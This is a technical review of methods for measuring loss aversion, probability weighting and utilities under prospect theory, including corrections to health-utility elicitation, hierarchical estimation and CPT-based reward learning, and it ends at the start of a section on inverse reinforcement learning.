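The tradeoff method measures v for gains and v for losses on separate scales, so it doesn't measure loss aversion, which is how a step on one side compares with a step on the other. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) gives questions that connect the two scales.

They first used two short chains to find the probability that each person weights at one half, separately for gains and losses. With that probability, a single question gives the midpoint in value between any two losses. They set the value of losing 100,000 French francs at −1 and divided the range below it by repeated halving. Then came three linking questions, all with an even chance. Starting from a sure loss L whose value they already knew to be −0.25, they asked for

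1. a larger loss M, such that an even chance of losing M or nothing is as bad as losing L for sure;
2. a gain g, such that an even chance of winning g or losing M is as good as nothing;
3. a sure gain G that is as good as an even chance of winning g or nothing.

The first answer implies w−(0.5) v(M) = −0.25. The second then requires w+(0.5) v(g) = 0.25, and the third makes v(G) = 0.25. Both weights cancel, so G is the gain that offsets L in value. For a person with the 1992 medians, G would be 2.5 times L.

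The 48 participants were economics students near Paris with a monthly income of about 8,000 francs, and the stakes were hypothetical. The probability that received a weight of one half had a median of 0.60 for gains and 0.59 for losses. The gain needed to offset a loss was about twice the loss. Power functions fitted to each participant had a median exponent of 0.72 for gains and 0.73 for losses, but both fell to about 0.57 when the researchers ignored probability weighting. Earlier tradeoff studies had found straighter curves for losses, with median exponents between 0.84 and 0.97. The researchers could not fully explain the difference, though this study's stakes were larger than those in most of the earlier ones.

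Their estimate of loss aversion depends on how they define it. Comparing the value of losing an amount with the value of winning it, over a range of amounts, gives a median ratio of 1.69, with 39 of the 48 students loss averse. Comparing only the smallest amounts, to capture the kink at the reference point, gives a median of 2.54. The second measure is very unstable for individuals. One student scored 71 on it and 2.94 on the first.

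Abdellaoui and colleagues also checked their results for consistency. They took four pairs, each a gain and a loss that should offset each other, and asked what probability of the gain would make each gamble just acceptable. The theory implies the same answer every time. The medians were 0.64, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.52, from the largest stakes to the smallest, and the differences were too large to be due to chance. Either errors had built up or people weight probabilities differently when more is at stake. The second would be worse for the method, because a weight cancels only if it stays the same when the stakes change.

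### Errors that accumulate along the chain

Because each answer becomes part of the next question, a mistake early on displaces everything after it. Wakker and Deneffe estimated that if the errors are independent and equally large, the ninth value is about three times as uncertain as the first. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, worked out what this does to the value curve. The analyst sets the values of the two ends at 0 and 1 by definition, so the uncertainty is greatest in the middle. In a chain of n steps, the variance of the value of point i is

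i × (1 − i/n) × (error variance) / w(p)².

In a six-step chain this makes the middle point's variance 1.8 times that of the first. By the same formula, halving w(p) quadruples the variance, so a small p is a poor choice. Blavatskyy finds that if all types of question are equally prone to error and w(p) is at most one third, an analyst who wants 11 or more points should use a chain of only two steps, find the probability whose weight is one half, and get the other points by halving. The 2007 study used this design.

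Bleichrodt and Pinto ran two simulations of 1,000 rounds each, with random errors of 5%, and concluded that error accumulation was not a problem. At worst, the error in a weight was 4.8% of the weight, but that figure is for the group average. Averaging nearly 50 people shrinks independent errors about sevenfold, so for one person the same weight could be off by roughly a third. The larger error matters for reward learning, which usually concerns an individual.

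When Bleichrodt and Pinto repeated some questions two weeks later, the answers had shifted by only a third of a year on average. But the standard error they report implies that the differences between a student's two answers had a standard deviation of about 1.9 years, and each step of the chain was only one to five years long in their pilot sessions. Because w is calculated from the chain, a single early mistake can distort the estimates of both v and w and create a false relationship between them.

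### What the method needs from the respondent

The questions are hard to answer. Wakker and Deneffe had to discard nine of the 54 people in the lifespan experiment because they could not answer, left gaps in their answers or preferred less to more. Four others gave chains that ran past the 100-year limit, since the analyst chooses where a chain starts but not where it ends. 16 of 81 participants simply added the same amount at every step, which gives the same answers as a straight value curve would.

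The 2007 procedure takes about 140 choices per person, not counting any consistency checks, and the interviews lasted about an hour. If people were paid according to their answers, a respondent who noticed that each answer becomes a prize in the next question could gain by exaggerating.

The method also can't be applied to choices that were only observed. A record of how a person drives or shops will almost never contain two gambles with the same probability and the same fixed outcomes, adjusted until the person was indifferent. The outcomes have to be adjustable too. A patient's chain could use hours of pain relief, for example, but not treatments that come in only three versions. The method may therefore be most useful as a benchmark for less demanding ones, and one later experiment used it that way.

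Even a perfect chain measures equal steps in v(R(o) − r0), the felt value of an outcome. These are equal steps in the underlying reward R only if v is linear. A person whose chain runs 100, 148, 199 may benefit less from each extra pound, or may benefit equally from each but respond less to larger gains. The tradeoff method removes w from the answers, but it does not show how much of the remaining curvature comes from R and how much from v.

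## Correcting answers with a known distortion

The tradeoff method needs a long chain of matched questions, and analysts often have only the answers to the usual, simpler ones. They can correct those answers if they also have figures for loss aversion and probability weighting. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed this in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* for decision analysis, in which an adviser measures a client's utilities and then calculates the client's best option. Advisers traditionally assume expected utility in both steps. Bleichrodt and colleagues keep expected utility for the calculation but use prospect theory to interpret the client's answers.

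Suppose an operation would either restore a patient with chronic pain to full health or kill them, and the patient would accept it only if the chance of success were at least 90%. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, an adviser who assumes expected utility gives life with the pain a utility of 0.90, and so recommends against the operation if its chance of success is 80%. Correcting with the 1992 medians lowers that utility to 0.65, and the adviser recommends the operation. The patient would refuse it if asked, so using the correction assumes that part of the refusal is a distortion the advice should ignore.

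### Probability equivalents and certainty equivalents

Two common questions compare a sure outcome x with a gamble between a best outcome M and a worst outcome m. To find a probability equivalent, the analyst fixes x and asks what probability p of getting M would make the gamble as attractive as x. Health researchers call this the standard gamble, and the patient above answered one. To find a certainty equivalent, the analyst fixes p and asks which sure outcome x is as attractive as the gamble. Let u be the underlying reward R, rescaled so that u(m) = 0 and u(M) = 1. Under expected utility theory, u(x) = p for both questions.

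The correction for a probability equivalent depends on the reference point. Since x stays fixed while p varies, Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that the person judges the gamble from x. M is then a gain of 1 − u(x), and m is a loss of u(x). The gamble is exactly as attractive as x when

w+(p) × [1 − u(x)] = lambda × w−(1 − p) × u(x).

Solving for u(x) gives

u(x) = w+(p) / [w+(p) + lambda × w−(1 − p)].

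For the patient's answer of 0.90, w+(0.90) is 0.712 and w−(0.10) is 0.170, so the corrected utility is 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or 0.65. Loss aversion and probability weighting contribute about equally, since correcting for either alone would give about 0.80. Both distortions make the patient demand a better chance of success, because death counts as a loss and the patient gives its 10% probability too much weight.

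In a certainty-equivalent question, the sure outcome changes from one choice to the next, so it is a less natural reference point. The proposal treats every outcome in these questions as a gain over the worst one. The gamble is then worth w+(p), so

u(x) = w+(p),

and lambda drops out.

The two formulas explain why the uncorrected methods disagree. A person with the 1992 medians finds an outcome with a true utility of 0.42 as attractive as an even chance of M or m, because w+(0.5) is 0.42. Using the certainty-equivalent method, an analyst who assumes expected utility therefore records a utility of 0.50. Asked for a probability equivalent of the same outcome, the person says 0.70, which the analyst records as its utility. Both figures are too high, but the second is much further off. For poor outcomes, the certainty-equivalent method records a utility that is too low, such as 0.10 for an outcome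 with a true utility of 0.19.

### Undoing v and w for other outcomes

Apart from lambda, the formulas treat felt gains and losses as proportional to differences in u. They therefore leave any curvature of v in the corrected utility. To remove that as well, the analyst needs the inverse of the value function:

v⁻¹(y) = y^(1/alpha) for y ≥ 0

v⁻¹(y) = −(−y/lambda)^(1/beta) for y < 0

If felt value is a power function of reward with an exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses, the patient's corrected utility is 0.67 instead of 0.65.

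The same inverse corrects the earlier collision estimates of 2,555 and 7,060. The first came from the sure loss of 25.55 that the person would accept to avoid a 1% risk. The analyst computes the felt value of losing 25.55, divides it by w−(0.01), which is 0.0397, and applies v⁻¹ to get a loss of 1,000, the true cost. The second estimate came from the payment of 71.3 that the person would require to take the risk. The felt value of that payment times w+(0.99) is about 39, so the felt value of the collision is −39/0.0397, or about −980. Applying v⁻¹ again gives a loss of 1,000. The corrected estimates agree because the same parameters were used to generate the answers and to correct them. With real people, an analyst can't count on having the parameters that generated their answers.

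Sometimes the analyst knows the decision weight and wants the probability, for example to work out what chance of success a patient would insist on. Prelec's function has an exact inverse:

w⁻¹(q) = exp(−(−ln q)^(1/gamma)).

Tversky and Kahneman's function has no simple formula for its inverse, but a computer can invert it numerically by repeatedly halving the range that contains the answer. To find the probability whose weight is one half, it first tries 0.5, whose weight of 0.42 is too low, then 0.75, whose weight of 0.57 is too high, and then 0.625, whose weight is 0.49. The search converges on 0.65, and twenty halvings bring the error below one in a million. The method works only if the curve rises throughout. When gamma is below about 0.28, the curve dips in the middle, and several probabilities can have the same weight.

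Answers about gambles with several unknown rewards are harder to correct. The decision weight of an outcome depends on its rank, and the ranks depend on the rewards the analyst is trying to find. The analyst can assume a ranking, solve for the rewards and check that they are in the assumed order. Each further unknown also requires another answer from the person.

### The 2001 experiment

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the correction on 51 people. They also measured each person's utilities with Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method. They excluded two people who refused to make tradeoffs and one whose answers all fit a utility that rises linearly with years of life. Half of the remaining 48 answered the certainty-equivalent questions before the probability-equivalent ones.

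The outcomes were lengths of life. For the probability equivalents, participants compared 5, 10, 15, 25 or 35 years for sure with a gamble between 40 years and none. For the certainty equivalents, they named how many years for sure would be as good as a 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% chance of 40 years.

Bleichrodt and colleagues report that the correction removed the discrepancies between the two methods. The individual answers are public, and their medians show how the correction does this. The table below gives utilities calculated from those medians with the 1992 parameters. Linear interpolation between the certainty equivalents gives values for the same five lifespans. This is cruder than comparing the methods person by person, but the pattern is clear.

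| Years for sure | Probability equivalent, uncorrected | Certainty equivalent, uncorrected | Probability equivalent, corrected | Certainty equivalent, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 35 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Before correction, the probability equivalents give higher utilities for every lifespan, and the difference is more than 0.2 for the two shortest. After correction, the largest difference is about 0.06 and the others are at most 0.02.

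Correcting for probability weighting alone does not make the two methods agree. If we assume that loss aversion does not affect the probability equivalents, the formula for both methods is u = w+(p), and 10 years get a utility of 0.47 from one method and 0.36 from the other. Over half of the original gap remains for 5, 10 and 15 years, and nearly all of it remains for 25.

Correcting the probability equivalent for loss aversion alone, however, brings it surprisingly close to the uncorrected certainty equivalent. The first gives 10 years a utility of 0.40, and the second gives 0.38. Agreement between the two methods therefore doesn't show whether the correction for probability weighting is needed.

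The tradeoff answers are more informative on this point. The median chain runs 0, 2, 5, 8, 12, 16.5 and 23 years in steps of equal value, so 8 years have half the value of 23. Without correction, certainty equivalents give a ratio of 0.31 and probability equivalents give 0.59. The full correction changes these to 0.48 and 0.50, while correcting for loss aversion alone gives 0.31 and 0.44. In this experiment, correcting for both distortions best matches the tradeoff method, which cancels w.

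### Tests with health questions

Oliver (2003), in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, tested whether the correction makes people's standard-gamble answers consistent with each other. He asked 30 people, mostly students, about gambles on 10, 20 or 30 more years of life. Some questions used the full range, from 40 years to immediate death, and others used a narrower one, such as 40 years to 10. If the method works, an analyst who measures the value of 10 years on the full range and inserts it into the narrower question should get the same value for 20 years as a direct question gives.

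Loss aversion alone can break this agreement. Consider a person with a lambda of 2.25 who doesn't distort probabilities and gives Oliver's median answers to the two direct questions, 0.75 for 10 years and 0.90 for 20. Their actual utilities are 0.57 and 0.80. Offered a choice between 20 years for sure and a gamble between 40 years and 10, they will require a 72% chance of 40 years to accept the gamble. The expected-utility analyst combines this with the earlier 0.75 and calculates a utility of 0.93 for 20 years, higher than the 0.90 from the direct question. Oliver's values also tended to be higher when he replaced death with a better outcome.

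Without correction, three of his seven comparisons showed a statistically significant inconsistency. The full correction also left three. Correcting for probability weighting alone raised the number to five, whether or not he took the sure outcome as the reference point. Correcting for loss aversion and applying the probability weights only to answers of 0.1 or less and 0.9 or more raised it to six. Only the version that corrected for loss aversion but not for probability weighting reduced the number, to one.

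The 1992 parameters fail here, but the study doesn't show that loss aversion alone is the right correction. It had only 30 respondents, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two values agree. Oliver suggests that weights estimated from gambles on money may not suit decisions about length of life. He also points out that young respondents might see even 40 more years as a loss, in which case the formula uses the wrong reference point.

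*Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) compares three versions of the correction, which differ in the person's reference point. If the person sees all the outcomes as gains, u = w+(p). If they see them all as losses, u = 1 − w−(1 − p). The mixed version is the formula already derived, in which the sure outcome is the reference point, with a gain on one side and a loss on the other. A stated 0.90 becomes 0.71 in the gains version, 0.83 in the losses version and 0.65 in the mixed version.

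They asked 45 healthy people about six states of rheumatoid arthritis, and analysed the answers of 43. For comparison, they used the time trade-off, in which a person says how many years in good health are as good as the rest of their life in the impaired state. Dividing the years in good health by the years remaining in the impaired state gives the utility of that state. The question involves no probabilities, so w can't affect the answer.

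The uncorrected standard gamble gave higher utilities than the time trade-off, and the all-losses version hardly changed them. The all-gains version came closest to the time trade-off, with no significant difference, while the mixed version gave lower utilities. Van Osch and colleagues nevertheless considered the mixed version theoretically more plausible. Their instructions asked people to imagine the impaired state as their current situation, and few people would judge their prospects by comparison with immediate death, as the all-gains version assumes.

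They conclude that the time trade-off itself gives utilities that are too high. People resist giving up years of life because they see them as losses, and they pay extra attention to years because they must answer in years. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities*, had already argued that departures from expected utility theory bias both methods. The usual explanation for the difference between the methods' results was that people value distant years less than near ones, which lowers time trade-off utilities and could in principle offset the upward biases.

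Van Osch and colleagues found too little of it for that. Assuming expected utility, they calculated from even-chance gambles that their median participant's utility for life years had an exponent of 0.80, where 1 would be a straight line. If w+(0.5) is 0.42, the same answers imply an exponent of about 1, so the downward bias would be smaller still. The argument is reasonable, but no one knows the participants' true utilities, and the data are also compatible with a mixed correction that goes too far.

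Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, corrected both methods using parameters measured for each person. The 97 students in Rotterdam who gave usable answers chose between medicines that would change how long they lived. The researchers used these choices to measure each student's value function, loss aversion and weighting functions without assuming a formula. They then corrected the standard gamble with the mixed formula and the time trade-off with a similar one. The table gives the average utilities for the mildest and the most severe of the three health states studied.

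| Correction | Mildest state, time trade-off | Mildest state, standard gamble | Most severe state, time trade-off | Most severe state, standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.390 | 0.518 |
| Measured curves | 0.492 | 0.506 | 0.279 | 0.319 |
| Fitted formulas | 0.496 | 0.598 | 0.295 | 0.387 |

With the measured curves, the methods no longer differed significantly. When the researchers fitted a power function and Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula to each student's answers, the gap in the mildest state remained and even grew slightly. Fitting parameters to each student was therefore not enough, because the shape of the curves also mattered. In contrast to Oliver's result, correcting the standard gamble for probability weighting alone substantially lowered the utilities of all three states, as did correcting for loss aversion alone.

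The corrected values are hard to believe. The mildest state has a utility of 0.49, which makes a year in it worth about half a year in full health, even though it involves only limited problems with mobility and usual activities. The official Dutch value is 0.876. Lipman and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their young, healthy sample and to their methods, since even the uncorrected time trade-off gave only 0.665. But the correction moved the result further from the official value, and two methods can give the same value when both are too low.

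### Average parameters and individual people

The most obvious objection to the 2001 proposal is that it applies the median parameters of 25 students in California to everyone. A patient may be less averse to losses than those students, or may not distort probabilities at all, and the correction would then introduce an error.

Bleichrodt and colleagues concede that the sizes of the biases are partly speculative. They recommend the correction only where the adviser can't point out inconsistencies to the client and let the client resolve them. Van Osch and colleagues defend using averages on similar grounds. They would prefer a person's own parameters, but these are hard to estimate and the health literature rarely provides them. Leaving the answers uncorrected amounts to setting lambda and gamma to 1 for everybody. If most people are loss averse and distort probabilities, the averages are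 better guesses than 1.

The individual answers from the 2001 experiment give some support to this defence. The utility of 10 years was calculated for each of the 48 people in the same way as in the table of medians. Before correction, the probability equivalent gives the higher utility for 34 people and the lower for 11. After correction, the split is almost exactly even, and the median gap between a person's two utilities shrinks from 0.22 to 0.09.

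For 13 of the 48, however, the correction moves the two utilities further apart. Most of these people's probability equivalents were no higher than their certainty equivalents before the correction. One participant would have given up a certain 10 years for a 15% chance of 40. Their certainty equivalents implied a utility of 0.35 for those 10 years, and the correction changes the two utilities from 0.15 and 0.35 to 0.12 and 0.34. An economist estimating the average value of a treatment can tolerate such cases if the errors balance out, but an adviser with a single patient can't tell from one answer whether the patient is one of them.

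These parameters vary widely between people. Lipman and colleagues found that 27 of their 97 students were not loss averse, and that 41 had a gamma above 1 for gains, which reverses the usual distortion. Their medians also differ from those of 1992, with lambda at 2, gamma at 0.92 and delta at 0.84. With these values, the chronic-pain patient's 0.90 would become 0.77 instead of 0.65, and the adviser would still narrowly recommend the operation with an 80% chance of success.

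Answers near certainty are also the most sensitive to small slips. With the 1992 parameters, the correction turns a stated 0.98 into 0.86 and a stated 0.99 into 0.91, so a change of 0.01 in the answer changes the utility by 0.05. More than half of the participants in 2001 gave a probability of 0.98 or higher for 35 years. Using individual parameters would not remove this sensitivity, and they take a long time to measure. Lipman and colleagues measured them in sessions that lasted about 55 minutes, including the health questions.

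## Estimating the reward and the distortion together

Lipman and colleagues needed one set of questions to measure each student's distortion and another to value the health states. A learner can instead take a single set of choices between uncertain options and search for the reward function and distortion parameters that together make those choices most probable. People then don't have to answer a chain of matched gambles, and the learner doesn't have to assume that a patient resembles 25 students in California. But the same choices must then determine alpha, beta, lambda, gamma, delta and r0 as well as the reward.

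### The likelihood of a set of choices

Suppose a list of features, phi(o), describes each outcome, and theta is the list of weights that the person puts on those features. The learner picks trial values for theta and for the distortion parameters, and then works through every choice in the data:

1. Compute the reward of each outcome, R(o) = theta · phi(o), the weighted sum of its features.
2. Subtract r0 and apply v, which gives the felt value v(R(o) − r0).
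3. Rank the outcomes of each option by reward and compute their decision weights from w+ and w−.
4. Multiply each felt value by its decision weight and add up the results, which gives V for each option.
5. Put the difference in V into the logistic rule, which gives the probability of the option the person chose.

The likelihood of the trial values is the product of these probabilities over all the choices. Computers usually add their logarithms instead, because a product of many probabilities becomes too small to store accurately.

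To illustrate the calculation with the collision example, suppose the features are minutes of delay and whether there is a collision. The weight on a minute is fixed at −1, so the only unknown in the reward is how many minutes of delay are as bad as a collision. A person accepts a 20-minute delay to avoid a 1% risk of collision, but takes a 10% risk rather than accept a 150-minute delay. The table compares four sets of trial values, all with kappa at 0.1 and no loss as the reference point.

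| Model of choice | Cost of a collision | Probability of first choice | Probability of second choice | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Expected utility | 2,555 | 0.64 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |
| CPT, 1992 medians | 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| CPT, 1992 medians | 2,555 | over 0.99 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Under expected utility, the first choice makes sense only if the penalty for a collision is more than 2,000 minutes, and the second only if it is less than 1,500. With the 1992 medians, any penalty between about 783 and 1,123 minutes makes both choices more likely than not. Two choices can't determine all the unknowns, and many other combinations of penalty and distortion would fit these two equally well.

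The best values are harder to find than for an expected-utility learner, whose log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the search can get stuck. The joint model's log-likelihood may have such peaks, so a careful analyst starts the search from several points and keeps the best result. The learner must also redo the ranking in step 3 whenever it changes theta, because new weights can change the order of the outcomes.

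### Fitting each person separately

Maximum likelihood estimation takes the parameter values with the highest likelihood. Stott used it to compare 256 versions of CPT on real choices. The prizes were sums of money, so he had no separate reward function to estimate. He asked 96 people at the University of Warwick to choose between 90 pairs of gambles, with prizes from £0 to £40,000. At the end he played out one of each person's choices, with the prizes scaled down to at most £5. He then fitted every version to each person's choices separately, which took 24,576 fits.

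Someone who chose at random would pick each option with probability 0.5, for a log-likelihood of 90 × ln 0.5, or −62.4. A perfect prediction would score 0. The median fit scored −37.2, equivalent to a probability of 0.66 for each choice the person made. Stott considered this reasonable, given how often people change their minds when asked the same question twice.

A model with more parameters can always fit at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so he compared the versions by the Akaike information criterion,

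AIC = −2 ln L + 2k,

where L is the highest likelihood and k the number of parameters. Lower is better, and an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worth including. For each person he ranked all 256 versions. The winner, with a power value function, Prelec's one-parameter w and the logistic rule, had an average rank of 48.9, so it was far from the best version for everyone. Six others were not significantly worse. Several of them used Luce's choice rule, which depends on the ratio of the two values rather than their difference.

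How the parts interacted is more troubling for anyone who wants to interpret them separately. Prelec's one-parameter w performed best with value functions that fitted well, but it was among the worst with the two that fitted badly, a straight line and a quadratic. His two-parameter version performed best with those two. Stott attributes this to the extra parameter in w making up for a poor v. Similarly, in reward learning, if the list of features leaves out something the person cares about, the fitted distortion may shift to account for it.

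The parameter estimates were also far from those of 1992. One of the versions used a weighting function with two parameters,

w(p) = s p^r / [s p^r + (1 − p)^r],

in which s raises or lowers the whole curve and r bends it. The median r was 0.96, which gives almost no bend, and the median s was 1.40. The median exponent of the value function was only 0.19, compared with 0.88 in 1992. A person with these three values would find an even chance of £100 or nothing as good as about £6 for sure, where the 1992 medians imply £37.

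Stott suggests that the large prizes, the payments and his choice of questions may have contributed to the low exponent. He had selected the 90 pairs from 1,889 candidates partly because earlier researchers had found that a higher w and a lower exponent could explain the same choices as a lower w and a higher exponent. The logistic rule may also have contributed, since a low exponent keeps it from predicting near-perfect consistency when prizes are large. If so, the exponent reflects both how consistently people chose and how much they valued money.

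Stott recommends fitting several of the best versions and combining their predictions when giving practical advice, such as helping a patient with a medical decision. This protects the prediction from one bad choice of formula. Combining versions is less helpful for finding the reward, because they may attribute the same choice to different causes. Stott's gambles also had no losses, so the ranking gives no guidance on lambda, beta or delta.

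### Borrowing information from other people

Few people will answer 90 questions about risk, and fitting each person separately with fewer answers can produce absurd parameter values. For instance, if someone happens to refuse every gamble with a possible loss, their choices set no upper limit on lambda. Hierarchical Bayesian estimation reduces this problem by assuming that each person's parameters come from a common group distribution, which the learner estimates at the same time.

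Write psi_j for the parameters of person j and L_j for the likelihood of that person's choices. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what it assumes about the group before seeing any choices. It then computes

P(all parameters, given the choices) ∝ P(group) × product over people of [P(psi_j, given the group) × L_j(psi_j)].

The result, called the posterior, is a distribution over parameter values, so it shows how uncertain each estimate is. An unusual value is plausible only if the person's choices support it strongly enough to outweigh its rarity in the group.

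Suppose that lambda has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the group, and that one person's answers give an estimate of 4 with a standard error of 1. If both distributions are normal, the answers get a fifth of the weight and the combined estimate is 2.4. With ten times as many answers of the same quality, the combined estimate would rise to about 3.4. This pull towards the group mean, called shrinkage, makes the estimates more accurate on average, but someone whose true lambda is 4 gets a worse estimate until they have answered many questions.

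*Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, 2011) compared this method with separate maximum likelihood fits. It used both real data and parameter recovery, which means simulating choices from known parameters and checking whether fitting returns them. The hierarchical method had advantages over separate fits, but it tended to underestimate lambda when alpha and beta could take different values. The estimate of lambda from the real data was also low. It was below 1, which taken literally means that losses count for less than gains.

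The reason is that CPT can also make losses count for more through a beta larger than alpha. If alpha is 0.70 and beta is 0.88, losing x weighs lambda × x^0.18 times as much as winning x. With lambda at 1, this ratio is about 2.0 for stakes of 50, 2.3 for 100 and 2.6 for 200. Noisy choices between such stakes will hardly distinguish a person with these parameters from one whose alpha and beta are equal and whose lambda is 2.25. The model can therefore predict the choices well and still give a lambda that suggests no loss aversion.

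Lambda also depends on the unit of measurement unless alpha and beta are equal. Converting a person's stakes from pounds to pence can lower the fitted lambda from 1 to about 0.44, even though the predicted choices stay the same. Balcombe, Bardsley and colleagues, in *Estimating Parametric Loss Aversion with Prospect Theory*, argue that researchers often overlook this when they compare values of lambda across studies. The problem is worse in reward learning because reward has no natural unit. A learner that lets alpha and beta differ has to fix the scale of theta before its lambda can be interpreted.

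Some researchers address the problem by setting alpha equal to beta. Balcombe and colleagues object that this assumption should be tested rather than imposed. In their hierarchical study of farmers in Ghana, they found that the power value function fitted best, and they rejected equal exponents. They propose reporting loss aversion as an average over a range of stakes, with more weight on the stakes that matter most to the people concerned. By that measure, most farmers were mildly loss averse, especially at larger stakes. The average is easier to interpret than lambda alone, but it depends on the range the researcher picks.

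Hierarchical methods have nonetheless become common in this field. Murphy and ten Brincke found in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* that a version without full Bayesian priors also made individual estimates significantly more reliable than other common methods did. Balcombe and Fraser (2025) used the Bayesian version in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods* to fit a richer model, in which the value function can bend differently for small stakes and the amount of noise can differ between gambles with only gains, only losses, and both.

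People's choices were more predictable when only gains were at stake, so a single kappa for all gambles would have been wrong. The simplest version of the model put beta above 1, which would make v for losses bend in the opposite direction from the one prospect theory describes. In the more flexible versions, beta was at or below 1. Yet these people's probability weights for losses were strongly opposite to Tversky and Kahneman's. Balcombe and Fraser warn that as such models become more flexible, a wide range of parameter values may explain the same choices. Priors and shrinkage can then keep the estimates within a sensible range, but the estimates will partly reflect the researcher's assumptions.

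An analyst who uses this method to learn rewards must also decide which parameters to pool across people. People may differ far more in what they want than in how they weight a 1% risk. Pooling theta as well would pull the estimated rewards of a patient with unusual priorities towards those of the average patient, which individual reward learning is supposed to avoid. One could instead pool only the distortion parameters and estimate theta separately for each person, but none of these hierarchical studies tests this, since they all fit choices about money.

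### A robot among pedestrians

Tung and colleagues estimated a reward over features together with the CPT parameters. In their two-dimensional simulation, a robot moves through corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces while pedestrians walk nearby, sometimes approaching it head-on or blocking its way in groups. The robot has seven types of action, such as going forward, slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, they ran the simulation 50 times with different random pedestrian behaviour and treated the 50 results as the action's possible outcomes.

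Five features describe an outcome. The table gives the true weights, which the learners had to infer.

| Feature | True weight |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance to a pedestrian | 0.10 |
| How far the robot makes pedestrians deviate | −0.20 |
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Simulated users with these weights compared pairs of actions. One type of user maximised expected utility, apart from noise. A second had the 1992 median parameters, and a third had a stronger distortion, with alpha and beta at 0.80, lambda at 3, and gamma and delta at 0.50. Two learners used maximum likelihood to fit these comparisons. The expected-utility learner estimated only the five weights, while the CPT learner estimated the weights and the distortion parameters together.

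The researchers tested the learners on new scenes and measured action regret, which is how much worse the learner's chosen action was than the user's, by the user's own valuation. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With users who followed CPT, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, and the expected-utility learner's stayed higher. The expected-utility learner had the lower regret when users maximised expected utility.

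Tung and colleagues suggest that the CPT learner can separate reward weights from risk sensitivity. Their measure does not establish this, because it compares actions rather than comparing the learned weights with the true ones. An expected-utility learner that overestimates the penalty for a collision, as in the earlier example, would still have zero regret on choices about the same 1% risk. A CPT learner could likewise combine wrong reward weights with a wrong distortion and still choose well in scenes that resemble its training data.

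Sampling each action 50 times also limits what the experiment can show about rare events, because the smallest nonzero probability an outcome can have is 2%. A collision with a true probability of 0.1% would be missing from about 95% of the sets of 50 samples, and would be at least 20 times too likely in the rest. The simulated users judged these samples, so the comparison between learners is fair, but it leaves out the very small probabilities that people distort most.

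The results may not apply to people, mainly because the study had no human subjects. Each simulated user followed one of the two models exactly, apart from random noise, and we can't assume that real pedestrians or passengers would do the same. The researchers also put the 1992 gamma into Prelec's formula, although Tversky and Kahneman had estimated it for their own. This gives a 1% chance of a gain a weight of 0.079 instead of 0.055, so even the simulated user with the median parameters distorts small probabilities more than the 1992 students did. Nor do the researchers state the reference point, which determines whether a slow but safe route counts as a gain or a loss.

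### Online purchases

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Personalized Risk Preferences for Recommendation*, fitted prospect theory to choices people had made for their own purposes, using data that include millions of purchases and ratings from Amazon and other websites. They treat a product as a gamble whose outcome is the buyer's satisfaction, from one to five stars, with probabilities taken from other customers' ratings. The gain or loss is measured relative to the rating the buyer expects and multiplied by the price. They assume that the buyer chose the purchased item over two random items the buyer had never interacted with, and they fit the parameters by maximising the likelihood of those choices.

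To test the model, they had it rank each person's most recent purchase among 100 other random items. The model did better than four other recommendation methods on all six data sets. For electronics, its score for placing the purchase near the top of the list was 21.1, against 19.5 for the best competitor. None of the four competitors was the same model with the distortion removed, so the comparison doesn't show that prospect theory produced the improvement.

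The fitted parameters are even weaker evidence about the buyers. Ge and colleagues restrict them to values that make everyone loss averse and prone to overweight small probabilities, so the model cannot represent the 27 students whom Lipman and colleagues found not to be loss averse. Three of the data sets had no prices, so every item in them costs the same in the model. The random items may also be products the buyer never saw, and not buying an unseen product is no evidence of a person's attitude to risk.

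Each person has a different alpha, lambda and gamma for every product. By Ge and colleagues' formula, the model for films and television has about 11.7 million parameters, fitted to fewer than 730,000 recorded interactions. They penalise large values to prevent overfitting, but a "risk attitude" that changes from one film to the next can easily end up reflecting that someone likes comedies. The model also assumes most of the reward, since it learns the expected rating but takes the rest of the formula for gains and losses as given.

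## Recovering rewards from sequences of decisions

The methods described so far treat each choice as a separate gamble, but one choice can affect later ones. For example, a patient who starts one treatment may rule out another. Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, the actions available in each state, a probability for each possible next state, and a reward for each step. It usually also has a discount factor, d, which is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner observes which actions a person takes in which states of an MDP and looks for rewards that explain them.

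### Why the usual recursion fails

A person who maximises expected reward can solve an MDP one step at a time. Write r for the reward of a step and s' for the state that follows. The value of action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + d × (value of the best action in s')].

This recursion works because averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging once over every possible future. With probability weighting, the two results differ.

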